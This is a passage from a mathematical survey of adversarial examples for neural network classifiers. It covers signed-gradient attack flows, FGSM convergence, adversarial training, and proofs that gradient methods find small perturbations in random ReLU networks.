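These flows move at unit speed in the ℓp norm, so the elapsed time equals the ℓp length of the path. The lemma that assumes a lower bound on the gradient norm still holds in this form: if the starting margin is m and ‖∇g‖_q ≥ c at every point within an ℓp distance R > m/c of x₀, the flow reaches the decision boundary along a path of ℓp length at most m/c. For a signed attack, c is a lower bound on ‖∇g‖₁.

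The choice of norm affects the size of the perturbation. On a linear classifier with 784 inputs and weights that resemble independent Gaussian draws, the signed flow reaches the boundary with a perturbation about 25% longer in ℓ2 norm than the shortest one. The ℓ2 flow finds that shortest perturbation, but its largest change to any coordinate is about 2.7 times that of the signed flow. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget therefore gains considerably from signed steps on this classifier.

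Taking signs also removes the slowdown of gradient flow on the logistic loss, because the factor 1/(1 + e^g) is positive and doesn't change the sign of any gradient component. With two labels, the signed flows on the loss and on the margin therefore follow the same path at the same speed. In floating-point arithmetic, the attack still fails if the gradient rounds to zero.

### Curves of maximal slope

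The velocity −sign(∇g) jumps when a derivative changes sign, even if g is smooth, so the standard existence theorem and Euler error bounds do not apply. Weigand and colleagues solve this problem by defining gradient flow so that the velocity need not be unique or continuous.

They attack the loss and define an energy E(x) = −J(x), so that a successful attack lowers E. Santambrogio's criterion for ordinary gradient flow requires E to fall at a rate of at least ½‖x'‖² + ½‖∇E‖². More generally, a "p-curve of maximal slope" satisfies

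dE/dt ≤ −(1/p)‖x'‖^p − (1/q)‖∇E‖_*^q.

The dual norm ‖∇E‖_* is the fastest rate at which E can change per unit of distance. It is ‖∇E‖₂ if the ℓ2 norm measures distance and ‖∇E‖₁ if the ℓ∞ norm does. As p goes to infinity, the term (1/p)‖x'‖^p goes to zero for any speed up to 1 and to infinity for any higher speed. The exponent q goes to 1. The limiting conditions are

‖x'‖ ≤ 1 and dE/dt ≤ −‖∇E‖_*.

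A curve that satisfies these conditions is called an ∞-curve of maximal slope. The ∞ refers to the exponent on the speed, not to the norm, which is chosen separately. With the ℓ2 norm, the curve follows the normalised gradient, and with the ℓ∞ norm it follows the signs of the gradient's components.

For E(x) = x²/2 in one dimension, the ∞-curve starting at x = 1 is 1 − t until it reaches the minimum at time 1 and stops, whereas ordinary gradient flow approaches the minimum but never reaches it.

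To prove that these curves exist, Weigand and colleagues adapt the repeated-minimisation definition of gradient flow. They replace the penalty on distance with a constraint, so that x_{k+1} minimises E over the ball of radius τ around x_k. Each step lasts time τ and covers a distance of at most τ, so the speed never exceeds 1, and a compactness argument gives a limit curve as τ goes to zero.

We still have to show that E falls fast enough along this curve. Let z minimize E within distance τ of x. The ball of radius r around z lies inside the ball of radius τ + r around x, so increasing the permitted distance from τ to τ + r lowers the minimum by at least as much as the best move of length r from z lowers E. For small r, that move lowers E by about r‖∇E(z)‖_*. Adding up these decreases and letting τ go to zero gives the required inequality.

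The curves also satisfy a differential inclusion. By the chain rule, dE/dt = ∇E·x', and at a speed of at most 1 this rate cannot be below −‖∇E‖_*. The definition requires it to be no higher, so the velocity must achieve the fastest possible descent:

x'(t) minimises ∇E(x(t))·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1, for almost every t.

In the ℓ∞ norm, coordinate i must have velocity −sign(∂_i E) when ∂_i E is nonzero, but may have any velocity between −1 and 1 when ∂_i E is zero, which allows the curve to slide along the set where ∂_i E = 0. In the ellipse example, with g as the energy, the signed flow moves diagonally from (2, 1) to (1, 0), where it crosses the decision boundary at time 1. The perturbation there has ℓ∞ norm 1, the smallest possible. The flow then continues along the x₁-axis, where ∂₂g is zero and the second coordinate stays at rest.

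### Convergence of the signed steps

Finding the lowest point of E in a ball is usually too expensive for an attack. Weigand and colleagues therefore replace E with its linear approximation at x_k and minimise

E(x_k) + ∇E(x_k)·(x − x_k) over ‖x − x_k‖ ≤ τ.

In the ℓ∞ norm, a solution is

x_{k+1} = x_k − τ sign(∇E(x_k)) = x_k + τ sign(∇J(x_k)),

which is the signed step. It is also a step of Euler's method for the inclusion. FGSM takes one such step of size ε, so it approximates the whole flow up to time ε by a single straight line. (The 2024 preprint has a plus sign in its general formula for the step in terms of ∇E, which would make the attack lower the loss. The preceding lemma and the proof correctly have a minus.)

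If the gradient of E has Lipschitz constant L, measured in the dual norm, the linear approximation is wrong by at most ½Lτ² over one step. There are T/τ steps up to time T, so the errors add up to at most ½LTτ, which vanishes as τ goes to zero. In the limit, the linearised steps therefore satisfy the same inequality as the exact minimisation.

Weigand and colleagues prove that if an attack takes n steps of size ε/n without clipping, then as n grows, a subsequence of the runs converges at every time up to ε to an ∞-curve of maximal slope. The steps cover a total distance of at most ε, so they never leave the budget. The theorem covers every ℓp norm from p = 1 to p = ∞, provided that the attack uses the steepest step for that norm and the budget uses the same norm. In the ℓ∞ case, this attack is what Tao and colleagues call iterated FGSM.

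The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an attacker cannot use it to estimate how close ten or a hundred steps come to the flow. It also does not guarantee that the flow reaches the worst perturbation in the budget, since an ∞-curve, like ordinary gradient flow, can stop at a local minimum of E.

### Clipping to the budget

Attackers often continue after some coordinates have reached their limits. To include the budget in the flow, Weigand and colleagues add to E a function that is zero inside the budget and infinite outside. The minimisation step must then choose the best point within both τ of x_k and ε of x₀. A clipped signed step looks different because it applies the budget only after moving.

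For an ℓ∞ budget, the two procedures agree. Both limits define cubes with sides parallel to the axes, so their intersection is a box. A linear function on a box is minimised by moving each coordinate as far as permitted in the direction that lowers the function, and clipping produces exactly that point. The same argument applies when the attack must also keep every pixel in its valid range, because the allowed region is still a box.

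Weigand and colleagues use this agreement to prove that clipped signed steps converge over any time T, again along a subsequence. In the limiting flow, a coordinate that reaches its bound stays there as long as the sign of its derivative pushes it outwards, and moves back at full speed if the sign changes.

Projection onto a Euclidean ball does not have this property. Suppose the budget is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the current point is (1, 0), and the direction of steepest descent is (1, 1)/√2. A step of length 0.5 ends at about (1.35, 0.35), and projection moves it back to (0.97, 0.25). The best point within both the budget and the step length is (0.88, 0.48), almost twice as far from (1, 0).

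Smaller steps do not remove the difference. Projection cancels the outward part of each step, so the attack initially moves along the circle at only 71% of the permitted speed, while an ∞-curve moves at full speed. Both move in the same direction in this example, but the directions can also differ if the attack combines signed steps with a Euclidean budget. Weigand and colleagues say that budgets other than the cube need a more refined analysis.

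### Several flows from the same input

The convergence theorems refer to subsequences because the signed flow need not be unique. Weigand and colleagues give the example

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

The second component of the gradient (1, 0) is zero, so the inclusion allows the second coordinate any velocity from −1 to 1. From the origin, both (−t, 0) and (−t, −t) are ∞-curves of maximal slope in the ℓ∞ norm. Ordinary gradient flow has only the first solution. Solutions are also not unique in the ℓ1 norm for g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, because the flow can divide its movement between the two coordinates in any proportion.

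If only one ∞-curve starts at x₀, the full sequence of attacks, not just a subsequence, converges to it as τ goes to zero. If several start there, different sequences of step sizes might lead to different curves. Weigand and colleagues leave open whether the full sequence converges, but they do not expect it to in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

In their example, both curves lower the margin equally fast, but that is not always so. Take

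g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ − x₂²

and start at the origin. One signed flow stays on the x₁-axis, where the derivative in x₂ is zero, and reaches the boundary at time 1. Another leaves the axis at once and follows (−t, t). Its margin is 1 − t − t², which reaches zero at time 0.62. An attack that sets sign(0) = 0 takes the slower route at every step size, while one that sets sign(0) = 1 takes a faster one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8, only the second attack would succeed.

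The lower bound on the gradient still guarantees that every solution reaches the boundary. In this example, ‖∇g‖₁ is at least 1 everywhere and the starting margin is 1, so every signed flow reaches it by time 1.

Derivatives are rarely exactly zero in a trained network, but derivatives close to zero cause a related instability. Changing the margin from x₁ + 0.001x₂ to x₁ − 0.001x₂ hardly affects the gradient, yet it reverses the second coordinate's velocity under the signed flow. By time t, the two signed flows are 2t apart in that coordinate, while the ordinary gradient flows are only 0.002t apart. The two signed flows still end at almost the same margin, because the second coordinate contributes so little to it.

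### Networks with kinks

The proofs of convergence assume that the energy has a Lipschitz continuous gradient, which excludes ReLU networks. For unsigned steps, a separate argument shows that gradient descent still approaches solutions of the differential inclusion at kinks. That argument does not carry over to signed steps, and the following function shows that convergence can fail:

g(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| + ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½.

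A small ReLU network can compute this margin. An attack that starts at (1.05, 0.95) begins with a margin of 0.6. As long as x₁ + x₂ is positive, the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) when x₁ > x₂ and (−0.5, 1.5) when x₁ < x₂. On the line x₁ = x₂, where g has no gradient, we assume the attack uses the gradient from either side. Every signed step therefore moves by (−τ, τ) or (τ, −τ), which leaves the sum of the coordinates unchanged. The sum stays at 2, so the margin never falls below ½, however small τ is.

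By contrast, the flow reaches the line x₁ = x₂ at time 0.05, follows it towards the origin and flips the label at time 0.55. Weigand and colleagues' existence theorem and characterisation of the velocity also apply to convex functions such as this one, if one replaces the gradient at a kink by the subgradients with the smallest dual norm. On the line, these include (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the velocity (−1, −1), which points along the line, gives the fastest descent for all of them.

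Signed steps fail here because the average of the gradients' signs differs from the sign of their average. Near the line, the two gradients average to (½, ½), so unsigned gradient descent zigzags but still moves towards the origin. The two sign vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to zero, so signed steps make no net progress. This failure cannot happen when the gradient is continuous, because a coordinate's sign can then change only where its derivative passes through zero, and the inclusion does not fix that coordinate's velocity there. Tao and colleagues also mention simple convex functions on which signed steps do not converge.

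Crossing the kink in the example changes the gradient by 4 in ℓ1 norm, twice the gradient's own norm of 2. Near-linearity rules out such large changes. Let v be the gradient at x₀, and suppose that ‖∇g(x) − v‖₁ ≤ r wherever the gradient exists within the ℓ∞ budget. Then FGSM lowers the margin by at least ε(‖v‖₁ − r), and no perturbation within the budget can lower it by more than ε(‖v‖₁ + r). If r is a tenth of ‖v‖₁, one signed step achieves at least 9/11 (about 82%) of the largest possible decrease, even in a ReLU network.

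Weigand and colleagues tested convergence numerically on a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. They trained one version with ReLUs and another with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape. They could not compute the limiting flow, so they compared the signed attack with the scheme that minimises the true energy within each ball. For each step size, they ran both methods from 50 starting points, recorded the largest ℓ∞ distance between the two during each run, and averaged these distances.

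The average distance went to zero for both networks as τ shrank, but faster for the GeLU network. This agrees with the theory for smooth networks and suggests that signed steps can also behave well on a ReLU network. The result is weaker evidence than a comparison with the flow, since both schemes could in principle have the same error. Results on two-dimensional inputs are also a poor guide to how often a path meets problematic kinks in an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

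Weigand and colleagues point to the minimising scheme as a possible reason for the slower convergence with ReLUs. Their example is the energy −x₂ − max(x₁, 0.1), starting at the origin. The signed attack uses only the local gradient, (0, −1), and moves straight up. If τ exceeds 0.1, the minimising scheme can reach the region beyond the kink and moves diagonally. The solution is also not unique here, because the derivative in x₁ is zero before the kink and the inclusion permits both directions.

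### Attacking a whole data distribution

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier robust by training it on attacked inputs. The inner problem is to find, for each example, the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the average of these losses. Weigand and colleagues describe the inner problem as a flow that moves all the data at once while the weights stay fixed.

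They measure the distance between two data distributions with a version of the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which is the smallest r such that moving probability between inputs by at most r can turn the first distribution into the second. Moving probability from one label to another counts as an infinite distance. A distribution within distance ε of the original data therefore corresponds to an attack that changes each input by at most ε and leaves its label alone.

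With this distance, the average of the highest losses equals the highest average loss:

average over the data of max J(x̃, y) over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε = max over distributions within distance ε of the average of J.

The equality holds because every example has its own budget, so the attacker can choose the worst perturbation for each one independently. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average of the distances moved, which would let the attacker move a few examples much further than the rest.

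The flow separates by input in the same way. With minus the average loss as the energy of a distribution, Weigand and colleagues prove that a moving distribution is an ∞-curve of maximal slope exactly when almost every input follows the signed flow (or its counterpart in another norm) for its own label. They stop at time ε, which keeps every input within the budget because no input moves faster than unit speed. They say an earlier distributional attack by Zheng, Chen and Ren used ordinary gradient flow and needed a stopping time short enough to stay within the budget. Weigand and colleagues expect a similar result for flows that continue after some inputs reach the limit, but they have not proved it.

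The two maxima are exactly equal, but the flow is only a local search for the maximum. Weigand and colleagues published the journal version of this work in 2026.

### Adversarial training as a flow over the weights

Gu, Guo and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent*, also give a continuous model of adversarial training, but their flow moves the weights θ. In the algorithm they analyse, each training step begins with K steps of gradient ascent on a perturbation that starts at zero. These steps use the gradient itself, not its sign. The algorithm then takes one gradient step on the weights, with the perturbation added to the data. Both kinds of step have size η.

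All the examples in a batch share one perturbation. To leading order in η, it equals Kη times the batch's average input gradient, which Gu and colleagues insert into the update of the weights and expand in powers of η. On average, the attack has the same effect as adding

(Kη/2) × the expected squared length of the batch's average input gradient

to the training loss. With one example per batch, this term penalises the squared length of each example's input gradient. Training therefore favours weights for which the loss is less sensitive to changes in the input. The model also contains a correction for the finite step size, of the kind that Barrett and Dherin derived, and random noise from the choice of batch, so it is a stochastic differential equation.

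Gu and colleagues prove that the model reproduces the average behaviour of the weights up to any fixed time with an error of order η², if the loss is smooth enough and does not grow too fast. The perturbation shrinks in proportion to η when K is fixed, so their limit does not describe training against a fixed budget ε. Weigand and colleagues' limit keeps the budget fixed and shrinks only the steps within it.

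Gu and colleagues tested the predicted effect on logistic regression with five inputs, using 50 random initialisations. Models trained against attacks with more ascent steps had smaller input gradients. Average accuracy on unperturbed test data was 84% with ordinary training and 78% with ten ascent steps.

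## Random ReLU networks with shrinking layers: the proof that the flow succeeds

Gradient flow on the margin will flip the label if the gradient's norm stays large enough throughout a large enough ball around the input. Daniely and Schacham prove that most ReLU networks with random weights satisfy this condition if each layer is much narrower than the one before. To their knowledge, this is the first proof that a gradient method must find small ℓ2 perturbations in a large class of networks.

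### The model and the theorem

The network has t weight matrices, a single real output and no added constants:

f(x) = W_t σ(W_{t−1} ⋯ σ(W₁x)).

The matrix W_i has d_{i+1} rows and d_i columns. The input has d₁ = d coordinates, the hidden layers have widths d₂, …, d_t, and d_{t+1} = 1. All weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero.

The theorem concerns networks of fixed depth t whose input dimension d grows without limit. Each ratio of successive layer widths, d_{i+1}/d_i, must go to zero as d grows. For example, the hidden layers can have widths d^{2/3} and d^{1/3}, which are 10,000 and 100 neurons when d is a million.

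The main theorem applies to any nonzero input x₀ fixed before the weights are drawn. With probability tending to 1 as d grows, gradient flow on the margin flips the label within a path length of ‖x₀‖/√d, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Multiplying a weight matrix or the input by a positive number only multiplies f by that number, because ReLU satisfies σ(az) = aσ(z) for a > 0. We can therefore choose a convenient scale for the proof, and we choose the entries of W_i to have variance 1/d_i and ‖x₀‖ = √d. The values that reach each neuron then have constant typical size, and the flow has to succeed within a length of about √(ln d).

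### The gradient as a product of matrices

Call a neuron active at x if its incoming value is positive. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so the columns of the next matrix that multiply its output have no effect. Let W_i^x be W_i with those columns set to zero. Then

∇f(x) = W_t^x W_{t−1}^x ⋯ W₂^x W₁,

written as a row vector. W₁ keeps all its columns because they multiply the network's inputs.

Such a product can be short even if every matrix in it is large, because one matrix may nearly cancel the vector produced by the others. Daniely and Schacham rule this out with a property they call surjectivity. A matrix W with k rows is κ-surjective if the image of the unit ball under W contains the ball of radius κ around the origin. Equivalently,

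‖uW‖ ≥ κ‖u‖ for every row vector u with k entries.

The two conditions are equivalent because the image is convex and extends a distance ‖uW‖ in the direction of each unit vector u. A NeurIPS reviewer of Daniely and Schacham's paper doubted its remark that surjectivity is the same as a lower bound on the smallest singular value. The remark is correct if one counts k singular values, so that a matrix with more rows than columns has at least one that is zero.

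If every matrix in the product is κ-surjective, each one multiplies the vector's length by at least κ, so ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ κᵗ. κ-surjectivity requires each hidden layer to have at least as many active neurons as the next layer has neurons. About half the neurons of a random network are active at a given input, so each hidden layer must be at least about twice as wide as the next layer.

### Random matrices that can lose columns

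At x₀, the active neurons feeding into W_i depend only on the earlier matrices, so they are independent of W_i and ordinary surjectivity would be enough. But the flow's direction depends on all the weights, so the neurons active further along its path do too.

Daniely and Schacham avoid having to track them by asking for more. A matrix with d columns is (α, κ)-surjective if every selection of at least αd columns forms a κ-surjective matrix. Compare

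(1 0 0; 0 1 0) and (1 0 1; 0 1 1),

where the semicolon separates two rows. Both are 1-surjective. Deleting the first column of the left matrix leaves a row of zeros, which destroys surjectivity. The right matrix can lose any one column and remain 0.618-surjective.

For every fraction α between 0 and 1 there are constants κ and γ such that a Gaussian matrix W with d columns, k ≤ γd rows and variance 1/d is (α, κ)-surjective, except with probability exponentially small in d. The proof starts with a single unit vector u. The entries of uW are d independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so their squares add up to about 1. Deleting columns of W deletes the corresponding entries of uW, and the worst selection keeps the αd entries closest to zero.

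Even these entries have a total squared length bounded away from zero. For a small enough constant c, with overwhelming probability, fewer than αd/2 of the d entries have an absolute value below c/√d, so at least half of the retained entries are at least that large. For α = 1/5, the worst selection keeps about 0.4% of the squared length, compared with 20% for a random one.

So for small enough κ and some constant b > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^{−bd}, every permitted set A of columns satisfies ‖uW^A‖ ≥ 2κ, where W^A is W with the other columns set to zero. This bound covers the worst choice of A, so there is no need to count the possible sets.

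A covering argument extends the inequality to all unit vectors. In k dimensions, we can choose e^{Ck} unit vectors, where C depends only on κ, such that every unit vector is within 2κ/7 of one of them. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one of the chosen vectors is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which here is e^{Ck − bd}. This is exponentially small if k is a small enough fraction of d.

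Now take any unit vector u and let u′ be the nearest vector in the cover. A Gaussian matrix of this shape almost certainly stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, so

‖uW^A‖ ≥ ‖u′W^A‖ − ‖(u − u′)W^A‖ ≥ 2κ − 3(2κ/7) > κ.

Daniely and Schacham obtain this last step from a separation theorem for convex sets, but the triangle inequality is enough.

This part of the proof only needs the widths to fall by a large enough constant factor, independent of d. *Random Matrices and Erasure Robust Frames* (Wang, 2014) gives a sharper result: the smallest singular value of a Gaussian matrix stays above a constant whichever columns are removed, as long as the number of remaining columns exceeds the number of rows by a fixed percentage. With α = 1/5, any fixed ratio of widths above 5 is therefore enough.

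### How many neurons can switch off

The proof also requires many neurons to be active at every point the flow might reach. Given the earlier layers, a layer's incoming values at x₀ are independent Gaussians with variance of constant order. About half are positive, and if κ is small enough, at least 40% exceed κ. The output f(x₀) is also Gaussian with variance of constant order, so the starting margin is at most √(ln d) with probability tending to 1.

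Daniely and Schacham only sketch the proof of these facts. They treat the norm of each layer's output as constant, but it grows like the square root of the layer's width. Their conclusion about individual neurons is still correct.

Now let x be any point within κ^{−t}√(ln d) of x₀. Each matrix stretches vectors by at most a constant factor, and σ never increases distances. The incoming values of each layer, taken together as a vector, therefore change by at most B = constant × √(ln d). A neuron whose incoming value exceeds κ at x₀ can switch off only if that value falls by at least κ. If N such neurons switch off, the squared change is at least Nκ², so

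N ≤ B²/κ²,

which is a constant multiple of ln d.

For example, suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons has incoming values with variance 1. About 4,000 of them exceed 0.25. Moving the vector of incoming values a distance of 4 can switch off at most 4²/0.25² = 256 of those neurons.

If every hidden layer is much wider than ln d, at least a fifth of the neurons in each therefore remain active throughout the ball. All the matrices are (1/5, κ)-surjective with high probability, so the gradient has length at least κᵗ wherever it exists in the ball. By the lower-bound lemma, the flow travels at most √(ln d)/κᵗ before the margin reaches zero, and the ball is just large enough to contain its path. Returning to the original scale multiplies this length by ‖x₀‖/√d.

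### The flow at the kinks

The flow could still stop at a kink if some weighted average of the nearby gradients were zero, as happens for g(x) = |x| at x = 0. Daniely and Schacham's proof doesn't address this case, but their surjectivity property is strong enough to rule it out.

Let x be a kink inside the ball, and let A_i be the set of neurons in hidden layer i whose incoming value at x is strictly positive. These neurons are also active at every point close enough to x. The earlier count of switched-off neurons includes those with an incoming value of exactly zero, so A_i contains at least a fifth of the layer.

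Take any weighted average of the nearby gradients. Using the same weights, let v_i be the average gradient of the output with respect to the incoming values of hidden layer i, and let v_t = 1 for the output itself. The neurons in A_i are active in every gradient being averaged, so the entries of v_i that belong to A_i are exactly those of v_{i+1}W_{i+1}. The other entries of v_i can only add to its length. Therefore

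‖v_i‖ ≥ ‖v_{i+1}W_{i+1}^{A_i}‖ ≥ κ‖v_{i+1}‖.

Repeating this from the output down to the first hidden layer gives ‖v₁‖ ≥ κ^{t−1}. The averaged input gradient is v₁W₁, so its length is at least κᵗ. Every vector in the Clarke subdifferential satisfies the same lower bound, so the flow cannot stop at a kink.

This argument is consistent with the example of |x|. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer needs two hidden neurons to compute |x|, so its first layer is wider than its input and W₁ cannot be surjective.

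### A narrow last hidden layer

The main theorem allows the last hidden width d_t to grow arbitrarily slowly with d, but the theorem that Daniely and Schacham use to prove it requires d_t to grow faster than ln d, so the proof as written covers only networks that meet this requirement. The requirement matters because a constant multiple of ln d neurons might switch off inside the ball. A last hidden layer narrower than that could lose all its active neurons, which would make the gradient zero.

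A smaller ball removes this restriction. The radius contains √(ln d) only because the proof uses it to bound the starting margin from above. The starting margin typically has constant size, so any upper bound r that grows with d, however slowly, holds with probability tending to 1. With r in place of √(ln d), at most a constant multiple of r² neurons switch off in each layer. If r²/d_t goes to zero, for example with r = d_t^{1/4}, enough neurons stay active in every layer.

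The theorem therefore holds as stated. Letting r grow more slowly than √(ln d) shortens the guaranteed path but makes the starting margin more likely to exceed r. For a fixed failure probability such as 1%, r can be a constant, and the logarithmic factor disappears.

### The size of the constants

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Daniely and Schacham's paper warned that its asymptotic notation could hide large constants. For realistic input sizes, the constants are far too large for the guarantee to be useful. With α = 1/5, the proof requires κ to be below about 0.033, so a network with three weight matrices has a gradient bound κ³ of at most about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. For an input with a million coordinates, the guaranteed length κ^{−3}√(ln d) is more than 100,000, while the input's norm is 1,000. The guaranteed length falls below the input's norm only when the input has more than about 20 billion coordinates.

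The gradient is much longer than the bound. Each hidden layer halves the gradient's squared length on average, because half the neurons are inactive. With two hidden layers, the gradient at x₀ therefore has length about 1/2. The output also has a standard deviation of about 1/2, so if f were linear, the boundary would typically be about one unit away, which is ‖x₀‖/√d on this scale.

The perturbation cannot be much shorter than that. In the example with 10,000 and 100 hidden neurons, each matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 1.1, so f changes by at most about 1.33 per unit of distance. The median starting margin is about 0.34, and an input with this margin is at least 0.25 from the boundary. The scale ‖x₀‖/√d in the theorem is therefore correct, although the proof's constants are very loose.

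*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a corresponding lower bound on the ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary for infinitely wide networks. If the input's coordinates have constant size, this distance is with high probability at least about ‖x₀‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Along any direction fixed in advance, the distance is typically a constant fraction of the input's norm.

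### Gradient descent with small steps

Daniely and Schacham state that gradient descent with sufficiently small steps also flips the label, but they give no step size. For a fixed network and input, the claim follows because gradient descent converges to solutions of the differential inclusion as the steps shrink. If descent failed for a sequence of step sizes going to zero, some of its paths would converge to a flow that also fails, but the proof rules out such a flow.

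This argument does not bound the number of gradient computations, and the largest step size that works may depend on the weights and the input.

### Most networks and most inputs

The theorem fixes one input and then draws a random network. Daniely and Schacham deduce from it that, for any distribution of inputs, in most random networks the flow succeeds from most inputs drawn from that distribution.

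The deduction works for any distribution of inputs because the probability p that the flow fails is the same for every nonzero input. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the rows of W₁, which leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. The average failure rate over networks and inputs is therefore p. By Markov's inequality, the flow can fail on more than a fraction √p of inputs in at most a fraction √p of networks. If p is 1%, the flow succeeds on at least 90% of inputs in at least 90% of networks.

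The result does not cover every input of a typical network, since even a random linear classifier is robust at inputs parallel to its weight vector. The input distribution must also be chosen before the weights, because otherwise one could choose inputs that the network classifies robustly.

Training reverses this order, because it chooses the weights to fit the data. "Most networks" means most under the Gaussian distribution of weights, and trained networks may be very rare under that distribution. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi (2022) also warns that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones.

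### Results based on the distribution of the data

Other theorems assume nothing about the classifier and derive adversarial examples from the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the sphere, and suppose the density of its inputs is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. A random input from the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

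1 − V√(π/8) e^{−(d−1)ε²/2}.

The points with other labels together cover at least half the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, the set of points within ε of them is at least as large as it would be if they formed a half-sphere. In high dimension, nearly the whole sphere lies within a small distance of any half-sphere. For d = 784, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most about 1.25% of the class can be farther than ε from every point with another label.

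The theorem is weak if the data occupy a tiny part of the sphere, because V is then very large. When V is a million, for example, the bound at ε = 0.1 is negative. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to all such theorems, since natural examples may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that receive their label and may lie far from any boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generative model produces the data, and derives upper bounds on the robustness of any classifier.

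How concentrated the data are also determines whether a robust classifier can exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that one can exist only if at least one class places much of its probability in a set of small volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates from samples how strongly geometry limits robustness on real datasets, and concludes that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

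Daniely and Schacham's result applies even when the data permit a robust classifier. They consider this the more interesting case, because people solve the same tasks without being fooled by adversarial perturbations. Their proof also shows how an attacker can find the perturbation. Isoperimetry, by contrast, explains why adversarial examples are common but not why simple algorithms find them so easily, as Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

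### Changing only a few coordinates

Daniely and Schacham's work was inspired by Shamir and colleagues, who explain adversarial examples in terms of the number of coordinates that change, often called the ℓ0 distance. Shamir and colleagues argue that for a trained ReLU network of any depth and width with m classes, changing about m coordinates should be enough to give an input any chosen label.

Their algorithm takes an input with the target label and draws a straight line to it from the starting input. As the input moves along this line, the network's m output scores trace a path of straight segments. The algorithm then tries to reproduce this path by changing only the same m coordinates of the starting input at every step. Within each linear piece of the network, this means solving m linear equations in m unknowns.

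The method can get stuck at a kink when the step computed on each side leads back to the other. Similarly, a gradient flow can stay on a kink that forms a valley. Shamir and colleagues allow one extra coordinate to change, which gives the algorithm a choice of directions for getting past the kink. They do not prove that it always reaches the target, since its steps could keep shrinking and the algorithm could converge to an intermediate point.

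On an MNIST network with 256 hidden neurons, many of the method's 1,000 randomised runs failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into every other digit by changing the same 11 pixels. With 10 pixels, the algorithm found no adversarial examples.

The argument does not bound how far each coordinate moves. Shamir and colleagues left open whether a similar analysis was possible for ℓ2 distances. Daniely and Schacham give such an analysis for random networks, under much stronger assumptions about the weights.

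| | Shafahi and colleagues | Shamir and colleagues | Daniely and Schacham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Not too concentrated | Any | Any, chosen before the weights |
| Classifier | Any | Piecewise linear, without degenerate weights | Random ReLU network with shrinking layers |
| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm about ‖x‖/√d | About m coordinates, by any amount | ℓ2 norm about ‖x‖/√d |
| How to find it | Not given | Solving linear equations piece by piece | Gradient flow |

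### Two conjectures

Daniely and Schacham conjecture that their theorem remains true without the condition that layers shrink, but their proof cannot show this. If two successive hidden layers have 100 neurons each and half of the first layer is inactive, the matrix between them has only 50 nonzero columns. The matrix is then not surjective, and the row vectors that give zero when multiplied by it form a space of at least 50 dimensions. A proof for such networks has to show that the particular vector arriving from the output side is not close to this space, rather than bound the matrix's effect on all vectors at once. The theorem also does not cover the networks in Daniely and Schacham's own MNIST experiment, which have 100 neurons in every hidden layer.

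They also conjecture an analogous result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. A convolutional layer's full weight matrix has many repeated entries and zeros, so the theorem about matrices with independent Gaussian entries does not apply. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) describes later proofs that have settled large parts of both conjectures.

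## From a flow to a single step: wider, deeper and convolutional random networks

Daniely and Schacham prove that the margin's gradient stays large throughout a ball around the input, but they don't constrain its direction, so the flow may bend and the attacker has to follow it. Later proofs show that in most random networks, the gradient hardly changes in size or direction near the input. The flow then follows an almost straight line at nearly constant speed, so a single gradient step ends close to where the flow does.

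### The one-step lemma

Let x be an input with margin m = g(x). Choose an amount A by which to lower the margin, and take the step

x′ = x − A∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖²,

which has length A/‖∇g(x)‖. If g were linear, the margin would fall by exactly A. Let ρ be the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance of x:

ρ = max ‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ / ‖∇g(x)‖ over ‖δ‖ ≤ A/‖∇g(x)‖.

The lemma that Bubeck and colleagues prove is

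|g(x′) − (m − A)| ≤ ρA.

For the proof, let x_s be the point a fraction s of the way from x to x′. By the chain rule, the margin at x_s changes with s at the rate

−A ∇g(x)·∇g(x_s)/‖∇g(x)‖².

This rate would be −A if the gradient at x_s were still ∇g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the actual rate differs from −A by at most A‖∇g(x_s) − ∇g(x)‖/‖∇g(x)‖, which is at most ρA. Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the lemma.

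The margin at x′ is therefore at most m − (1 − ρ)A, and the label flips if A > m/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.1, aiming for a decrease of 1.12m is enough. The resulting perturbation is slightly more than (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as long as the shortest one, or about 22% longer. In the earlier ellipse example, no single step worked because ρ was too large.

The lemma holds for smooth functions and for piecewise linear functions. Bubeck and colleagues state it for every continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too broad, because such a function can rise even though its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists.

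### Three estimates for one hidden layer

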